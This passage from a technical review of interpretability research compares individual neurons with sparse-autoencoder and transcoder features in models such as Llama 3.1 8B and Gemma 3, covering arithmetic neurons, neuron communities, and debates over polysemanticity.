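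These failures are good evidence that the edits changed something narrower than a fact. They are weaker evidence about where the model stores facts, because an edit to a few neurons would also fail if many others helped produce the same answer.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Arithmetic makes these tests easier because every question has one correct answer and researchers can vary the numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does not count around a circle of twelve, although in principle it could, because months form a cycle.

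To find where this happens, the researchers searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carries the answer. They trained the directions so that copying a prompt's values along them into another prompt would also transfer its answer. For example, copying from "two months after April" into "six months after October" should make the model answer "June". This worked almost perfectly just after the feed-forward layer in layer 18. When they copied from a question about months into an ordinary sum at that point, the model answered with the uncycled total, such as 14, more than 60% of the time. (This figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high.)

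They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write in these directions, using the ratio that Stolfo and colleagues used for entropy neurons. The ratio is 1 if a neuron writes only in the answer directions. For addition, they used 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. They set the cutoff at 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed. All the neurons that passed for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours.

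The researchers selected these neurons by their weights rather than by the effect of removing them, so the removal test is less circular than it was for knowledge neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set the 28 neurons to zero, set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero, or reversed the sign of the 28 activations. The first three rows cover questions that add no more than one full cycle.

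| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons are important to all four tasks and account for most of layer 18's contribution. They are sufficient only in a limited sense, because attention and all the other feed-forward layers still work normally. The fall from 95% to 86% for addition comes mostly from sums of large numbers, which suggests the cutoff excluded some relevant neurons.

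Results for other wordings were mostly similar. The exception was a question about the time of a flight, where accuracy fell from 39% to 23% when the researchers removed the 28 neurons, and to 20% when they kept only those. So the neurons are not sufficient for every version of the task, even within layer 18.

The neurons' activations vary periodically as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Neurons with the same period work together. For 18 + 4, the period-5 neurons indicate that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it could be 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on. Two other neurons indicate that the answer is even, which rules out 7 and 17. Setting just these two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its odd-numbered neighbours. Reversing the sign of the activations does more damage than setting them to zero, because a periodic neuron's negative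 activations also carry information.

A neuron like this is hard to describe from the text that activates it. One of the period-10 neurons responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", and also responds to "seventeen hours after 16:00". Someone reading such passages might see a mixture of times and dates, although the neuron follows a single arithmetic pattern. It is less clear whether that pattern counts as a concept.

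Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve adding. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) covered all four arithmetic operations in three Llama models. They compared plain arithmetic problems with word problems and Python code, and found neurons from layer 16 onwards that were important in all three formats. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

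They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activations probably carry the answer itself, so the experiment shows that later layers can read the answer from the same neurons in every format. It doesn't show that the failed attempt was close to succeeding.

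### Do the same neurons recur from prompt to prompt?

A circuit for a task is more useful if the same neurons appear in it each time the model performs the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether this happens in five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated which neurons mattered most and kept the top 10%. They measured what share of each example's top neurons were also in the top 10% for at least half of the other examples. The median share was about 4%. For larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers), it was 78% to 89%, depending on the ranking method.

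Removing the few recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. Removing a task's own neurons also hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. Removing larger components, by contrast, did about as much damage whichever task they came from. When Li and Subramani compared two standard methods for ranking neurons, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 16%, so a published list of important neurons partly depends on the method used to produce it.

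### Finding groups without choosing a task

All these studies started from a task that a researcher had chosen, as did Arora and colleagues' work on circuits for verb agreement and state capitals. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Goodfire, November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues started from the neurons instead. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, which they call communities, and then asked what each group does.

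They first scored every neuron on about ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text:

score = |h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation at the final token and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score is a quick estimate of how much log p would change if the activation were set to zero. For example, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give a score of 0.6. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

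They then built a graph in which each neuron is a node, and linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than expected by chance. Suppose two neurons each appear for 1% of ten million prompts. If they were independent, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected count, or about 1,250 for this pair. Without this correction, neurons that matter on many prompts would be linked to almost every other neuron.

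The researchers then used the Leiden clustering algorithm to divide the graph into groups of closely linked neurons. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

Finally, they tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They allowed a group to pass on all of its layers or only some of them. They zeroed different sets of neurons in the chosen layers and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

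| Test | Neurons removed from the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Group is necessary | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layers are necessary | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The test of the layers checks whether the model needs them to make the prediction. If it didn't, keeping any harmless group of neurons would appear to be sufficient.

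### The "an" group

One group of neurons helps the model continue after the word "an" by promoting words that begin with a vowel, unlike the GPT-2 neuron that promotes " an" itself. The group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

That figure doesn't show how often the group matters when "an" appears, so Shilov and colleagues also sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to the group. They focused on six of the group's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These six layers together contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons, four of which are always on. On these prompts, the model gave its top prediction an average probability of 0.57.

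| Removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top prediction's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect, so on most of these prompts the six chosen neurons provide nearly all of what these layers contribute to the prediction. Removing only the chosen six did somewhat more damage than removing almost the whole of the six layers, possibly because the remaining neurons push the prediction towards other words when the six are not there to counteract them.

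Removing the group of neurons barely changed the model's predictions for a few prompts. These included common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase alone.

### Redundancy within the group

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers tried all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They kept all other neurons in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones. The table labels each neuron by its layer.

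| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four (without layers 5 and 14) | 0.65 |
| Three (without layers 5, 12 and 14) | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons shift the prediction in a similar direction and several combinations shift it enough. A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered and miss the group's combined effect.

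Some groups are much less redundant. A seven-neuron group helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in a file called Delta.exe. Removing one of its neurons raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model this covers

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group explained at least one layer, meaning that it passed all three tests at that layer. A single group explained at least four layers on 8.7% of the prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Groups of no more than 16 neurons explained at least one layer on about 6.7% of the prompts.

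With thousands of groups and many possible choices of layers, some groups will pass by chance. To estimate how often, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts, while the real groups explained 9.9%.

The same experiment provides further evidence that a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its function. Groups of neurons chosen by activation alone explained between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups did. Groups chosen by gradients alone explained 6.3%, and those chosen by the combined score explained 9.9%.

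Even for the 10.3%, "explained" has a narrow meaning. On many of these prompts, the group accounts only for what a few feed-forward layers add to the prediction, while attention and all the other layers run as usual.

Most of the groups also do something simpler than represent a concept. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 groups from examples of the prompts each group explained. It put 42% in a class for common phrases such as "each other" and 20% in one for suppressing particular words, as two neurons in layer 29 do with "fraction". Only 9% of the groups promoted the vocabulary of a topic such as football or abstract algebra, and these covered 3% of the explained prompts. Grammar groups were rarer but covered 15%. The researchers warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

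The method examines only the final token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions before others add them at the end, and the method can't connect the two sets. Each run of the clustering algorithm assigns a neuron to only one group, so a neuron that takes part in several behaviors will be missing from some of the groups it belongs in. Combining the six settings helps a little.

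The other 90% of prompts may have no such small groups of neurons, or the search may have missed them. The results depend on the training prompts and the clustering settings, and common behaviors are easier to find than rare ones because their neurons appear together more often. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

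## Do learned features describe the layer better than its neurons?

Shilov and colleagues found small groups of neurons that account for part of a model's computation, but only on about a tenth of prompts. Since 2023, most researchers have instead used the learned units of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which people and language models usually find easier to describe than neurons. But some of the newest evidence suggests that neurons capture what the layer computes better than these units do.

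### Two training objectives

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector a, such as the activations of all the neurons in a layer, and approximates it with a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(a − c) + bᵢ)
â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of unit i, eᵢ is its input direction, dᵢ is its output direction, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises

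loss = |a − â|² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that only a few units are active at a time. Each dᵢ has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single unit should have an activation of s, the loss is (s − f)² + αf, which is lowest at f = s − α/2. Two common variants reduce this problem. TopK keeps only the k largest activations at each token, and JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that unit.

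A transcoder has the same structure but predicts the feed-forward layer's output from its input x:

loss = |FF(x) − ŷ|² + sparsity penalty

An autoencoder describes activations that the model has already computed, while a transcoder can take the layer's place.

Neither objective rewards units for having one meaning, and sparsity is an imperfect substitute. Suppose a layer has one neuron for "red" and another for "car", and both have an activation of 3 on the phrase "red car". An autoencoder with one unit per neuron represents the phrase with two activations of 3, for a total of 6. A single unit halfway between the two neurons can represent the same vector with an activation of about 4.2, which incurs a smaller penalty. An autoencoder with spare units may therefore learn a "red car" unit, even though the neurons already separate the two concepts. The unit would be easy to describe, but it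 would reflect which words occur together rather than how the layer represents them.

### The early case against neurons

Bricken and colleagues made the best-known case for learned features in 2023, using a one-layer transformer with only 512 feed-forward neurons. They had first tried training models with very sparse activations, but the neurons still had several meanings when only one could be active at a time.

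They explain this with a toy model that has a single on/off neuron. Four contexts, A to D, are equally common, and each has its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, although nothing is in superposition.

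They therefore left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on eight billion of its activation vectors. Their main dictionary has 4,096 units, eight times the number of neurons. One unit responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fires. That share rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for the strongest. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

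To compare typical learned features with typical neurons, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations and scored each one on how specific and consistent an explanation he could find. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

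This is a large difference, but it comes from one rater and a very small model. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, 28 times as many as the small model, so its features need to share neurons much less. The autoencoder also had eight times as many units as the layer had neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. The autoencoder still learned many units for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", along with others that they couldn't interpret. A description such as "the word 'nature'" could score very well on an automated test. Because an autoencoder can produce units that are easy to describe even from a network with shuffled weights, a good average score is weak evidence that the original network represents the concepts described.

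*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4's descriptions to compare units in two small Pythia models. It compared them mainly in the residual stream, whose coordinates are not a privileged basis, so outperforming those coordinates is little evidence of outperforming neurons. The learned units' advantage was large in early layers but almost disappeared in the last one. Many scores were low in absolute terms; for example, a unit described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

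In feed-forward layers, many of their learned units were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many units as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to describe, leaving fewer usable units than neurons. The early layers were an exception.

The autoencoders also lost information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47.

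Shabalin and Piotrowski cite two later comparisons that also favored learned units. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that learned units were more interpretable than neurons. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoders scored higher than autoencoders. But Ye and colleagues, also in 2025, treated the strongest neurons in a layer as the units of an autoencoder and found that they did about as well as learned units on standard benchmarks. Part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from comparing all of a neuron's activations with the few strong activations of a learned unit.

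### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested a different claim, that learned units are needed to find small circuits. They used a subject-verb agreement benchmark. After "The parents", for example, a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Other sentences place a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

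They measured the model's preference, m, as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They then replaced either everything outside the circuit or the circuit itself with average activations, and calculated two scores:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]
completeness = [m(model without circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

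"Nothing" means that every unit under study is set to its average activation. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness, which measures whether the circuit is sufficient, is then 0.9. Completeness, which measures whether the circuit is necessary, is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite its name, a lower completeness score is better.

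Arora and colleagues switched from the coordinates of the layer's output to the layer's activations. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed much of the gap between neurons and autoencoder units.

They removed the rest of the gap by changing how they chose the neurons. The usual method was integrated gradients, the step-by-step calculation that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. It is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. The score for a neuron is

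score = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed sentence) × gradient of m

where the changed sentence has a subject of the other number. RelP calculates the gradient as if parts of the model were linear. In Swish, for example, it treats the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as a constant. It does the same with the divisor in each normalisation layer and with the way each attention head divides its attention.

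RelP also corrects for double counting in gated neurons, which multiply two readings together. If the readings are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 12 both times, for a total of 24, so RelP halves the gradients to make the two shares add up to 12. The researchers use these approximations only to choose the neurons. They then test the resulting circuits in the original model.

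With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder units. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when the researchers had no changed sentences and used zero as the baseline.

All 200 neurons could still have other functions in other sentences, and choosing between two verb forms is a narrow task. The connections are also hard to survey, because a circuit needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness.

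Arora and colleagues studied what neurons represent when a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, their method found 257 important neurons for this question. They sorted 23 of these, chosen for their especially meaningful descriptions, into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same categories in a different model using learned units.

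Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The results resemble those of the earlier study partly because the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and chose a separate multiplier for each group.

They tested one neuron more systematically, on 50 such questions. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on a majority of the questions. On the original question, for example, the model would answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that one neuron can have a predictable effect across many examples, at least within one kind of question.

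Shabalin and Piotrowski used RelP to study expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, which they elicited by repeatedly rejecting the model's answers to impossible puzzles. They found 41 neurons that a language model judged relevant, then multiplied the neurons' output directions by −4. The share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. The change to the weights was large, so the result is better evidence that these neurons can affect distress than that they normally produce it.

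### Learned units that match neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared circuits of neurons with circuits of transcoder units, they noticed that many of the units looked like neurons. They call a unit a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron pole.

In most of the 13 published transcoders they examined for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the matching units form a separate cluster rather than one end of a continuous range. The table gives results for transcoders with 262,144 units per layer. The first two columns of results are for one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last two are averages over the second half of the layers, with a cutoff of 0.7.

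| Gemma 3 model | Share of units, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of units, later half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Matching units fire more than ten times as often as other units on average, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. One unit per pole would fill about 5% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 16% for the 27B model. The share of activations rises steadily with model size in the single layer, but not under the stricter measure.

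In the later half of the layers, the share of activations ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeds half in seven. In 11 of the 13, the share is higher in the later half than in the earlier half. Matching units are therefore common in late layers, but how common they are varies a good deal between transcoders.

The matching units point in similar directions to their neurons and also behave like them. A neuron's activation predicts whether its matching unit fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a unit typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, if the neuron counts as firing only when it is among the 32 strongest poles. The unit might respond to a cleaner part of the neuron's activity, or it might just have a higher threshold.

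Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for the 28 arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in Llama 3.1 8B. In one transcoder, 87 units write in the same answer directions, and 63 of them closely match the neurons' output directions. Removing all 87 reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers consider the 24 artifacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 44.6 percentage points, so they may instead be a backup that matters only when the 63 are missing.

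A neuron can be important even if no learned unit matches it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a copy of one Gemma 3 4B feed-forward layer, with the same architecture and width, to imitate the original. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the copy, and the share fell to 28.2% when the copy was half as wide. Neurons with larger average squared activations were more likely to have a match. Imitation tends to preserve the neurons that contribute most to the output, whether or not they have one meaning.

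### Which units recur?

If a transcoder's features reflect the layer itself, a second transcoder trained from different random weights should learn them too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most units differed from one autoencoder to another. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, counting a unit as recurring if both of its directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a unit in the other run.

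| Units in the transcoder | Recurring units | Units matching a neuron | Both | Share of recurring units that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 32 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring units. Even the largest dictionary had only about as many recurring units as the layer has neuron poles (20,480). Autoencoders trained on the layer's output gave a similar result. In these, 83% of the units that matched a neuron recurred, compared with 1.2% of the others.

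Many of the units that don't recur seem to have changed little during training. In the TopK transcoders, the median cosine between a unit's final input direction and its random starting direction was 0.48 for units that didn't recur and close to zero for those that did. A unit's final direction can depend heavily on its starting direction. When training started from the neurons' input directions, 92% of units ended with an input cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster.

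JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. Of 262,144 units, about 67,000 recurred and only about 13,000 matched a neuron. The reported overlap implies that roughly 54,000 units recurred without matching any neuron. In the JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked, most active units had also moved well away from their starting directions. So recurring units mostly match neurons under some training methods, but not this one. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain the 54,000 units, which are the best candidates for something real that neurons don't capture.

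### Does a transcoder compute the output in the same way?

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly while relying on different information than the layer does. Suppose the layer's output depends on a quantity p, and another quantity, q, always equals p in the training text. A transcoder that uses q instead of p will be right on all ordinary text. But if a researcher changes p without changing q, the layer's output will change while the transcoder's output stays the same.

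The Jacobian can reveal this error. It is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. In the example, the layer's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so the cosine between them is zero. For a whole transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over its active units, where each contributes the product of its output and input directions:

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

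In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's Jacobian was about 0.3. The transcoder units that match neurons gave almost the same value on their own, and the remaining units gave about 0.05. An equal number of the layer's strongest neurons gave a value 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder did.

Neurons had an advantage in this test because their contributions are part of the layer's own Jacobian, and units that match neurons had the same advantage. The other units' low score is more informative, since a unit that combined a few neurons correctly could also have scored well. But the test covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions.

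### Reconstruction and prediction

We can also replace the layer with either kind of unit and compare what fraction of the variance in the layer's output each replacement leaves unexplained, or how far the model's predictions move from the original's, measured by KL divergence.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only about 50 neuron poles per token in Gemma 3 4B. Without training, this replacement did badly at both reconstructing the layers' output and preserving the model's predictions. They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. With this correction, neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders still reconstructed the output better. The same pattern appeared in other models. Further corrections improved the neurons' reconstruction but not the predictions.

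Pruning weak neurons hurts reconstruction because their many small contributions add up. Suppose 50 strong neurons each add a vector of length 1, and 4,000 weak ones each add a vector of length 0.1, all in unrelated directions. The strong neurons contribute a squared length of 50 and the weak ones 40, so discarding the weak ones loses 44% of the total squared length. A transcoder can learn directions that cover many weak contributions at once.

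Those contributions may hardly affect the predictions. Suppose the correct output is (10, 2), and only the second coordinate affects which token the model predicts. A transcoder that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of 4 but loses the second coordinate, whereas pruned neurons that output (6, 2) have a squared error of 16 but leave the prediction unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn isn't relevant to the model's behavior.

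The neurons may owe part of their advantage to the correction, which the researchers trained partly to reduce KL divergence. The usual transcoder objective covers only reconstruction and sparsity, so giving the transcoders similar extra training would make the comparison fairer. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published set of transcoders, beat the neurons on a measure of how completely a traced circuit accounts for the model's output. This was with between 10 and 100 active units per token, a range in which the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not beat the neurons.

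### Finding a concept with one unit

Transcoders have many more units than a layer has neurons, so we might expect them to include better detectors of particular concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with sparse probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, code, toxicity and factual recall. The table shows the average AUC when the probe could use one unit or sixteen.

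| Model | One neuron | One transcoder unit | Sixteen neurons | Sixteen transcoder units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons did at least as well as transcoder features in all nine combinations of model and transcoder. This is good evidence that neurons carry the information, but the bigram test showed that a unit can score well on a probe without representing the concept.

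Transcoders consistently did better than neurons on two-word phrases, including in the bigram test on Gemma 3 4B, but this advantage depends on the training method. On Qwen 3 4B, the passage that most activated the chosen unit contained the right phrase 0.6% of the time for neurons, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 21.7% for a variant trained to work with dictionaries of many sizes at once.

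The case for learned units is also stronger in early layers, where few of them match neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the share that do starts near zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may have more meanings, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. In the sort evals, learned units also kept their meaning better than neurons over a wide range of activations, which gives researchers more reason to use them when studying weak activations.

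### Units made from several neurons

The Russian word for "red" is an example of what a transcoder can add. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the word activates three neurons with mixed meanings, but one of the researchers' TopK transcoders has several units whose strongest activations are all on "red". The researchers approximated the output directions of two of these units as combinations of neurons' output directions.

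| Neuron responds to | Weight in first unit | Weight in second unit |
|---|---|---|
| "Red", "transparent", "visible" | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Colors in general | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| "Red", "ted", "teddy" | – | 0.21 |
| "Rid", "rig", "rip" | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| The letter R | 0.09 | – |

The combinations had cosines of 0.85 and 0.78 with the units' real output directions, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the first neuron alone. "Transparent" activates the first neuron but isn't a color, so a unit that also uses the color neuron can separate it from colors. The layer may therefore represent "red" with a few neurons that each have several meanings, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But both units are active on this prompt, so they may be overlapping parts of one pattern rather than two distinct concepts.

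In Gemma Scope's transcoder for the same layer, one unit closely matches the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and responds to the same mixture of words. A match between a learned unit and a neuron is therefore not evidence that either has only one meaning.

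## Do most neurons in current models have one main meaning?

The neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for "red", "transparent" and "visible" is polysemantic only if those words don't belong together. Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay that researchers often decide such cases too quickly. His working hypothesis is that the things that share a neuron are usually related, and that a neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture usually needs a better description.

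He helped establish the view he now rejects. He and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that introduced superposition to many researchers, and he later started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He also works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), and part of the new funding is for its core product. Goodfire gains if people believe that models are easy to understand, so outside checks of its figures would be useful.

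### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity through what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one pattern, then similar patterns, then patterns similar to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who compared only the first and last patterns would probably call them unrelated.

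He traces the idea to OpenAI's 2021 paper *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which studies CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The paper describes a CLIP neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, which look different but share a name.

Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so researchers who know one can infer almost nothing about the others. If each new response instead develops from an earlier one, the neuron's main meaning helps researchers predict its other meanings, and they can study neurons directly without first training an autoencoder to separate those meanings.

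One concept can resemble a second, and the second a third, without the first resembling the third. If every concept resembles 20 others, then, ignoring overlaps, one step leads to 20 concepts, two steps to 400 and three to 8,000. "Do it yourself" is two steps from "iy". A judge who accepted any chain of three steps would find a connection in many random mixtures.

The explanation also predicts the order in which a neuron's responses develop, so its training history narrows the possibilities. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", this chain would be wrong. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons develop during training and found the pattern everywhere he has looked. A blind test would be more convincing, since he knows what he hopes to find. For example, a judge could see a neuron's early responses and try to pick its later ones from a list that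 includes other neurons' later responses. If neurons mixed things arbitrarily, the judge would do no better than chance.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated kinds of text only because a person can't read some of that text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr".

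### The cat-and-car neuron

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues thought such a neuron probably groups unrelated things, but Cammarata now believes this one detects a V shape. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and foxes' faces also activate it, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

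The flames and the dobermann are the most useful of these examples. A neuron that detected animal faces and cars should respond to the dobermann and not to the flames, whereas the V-shape description correctly predicts this neuron's response to both. But Cammarata came up with that description while looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, and a loose enough idea of "pointed" could fit almost anything. Predicting the neuron's activation on new images would be a stronger test, especially if they included cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and the same test could be run on them.

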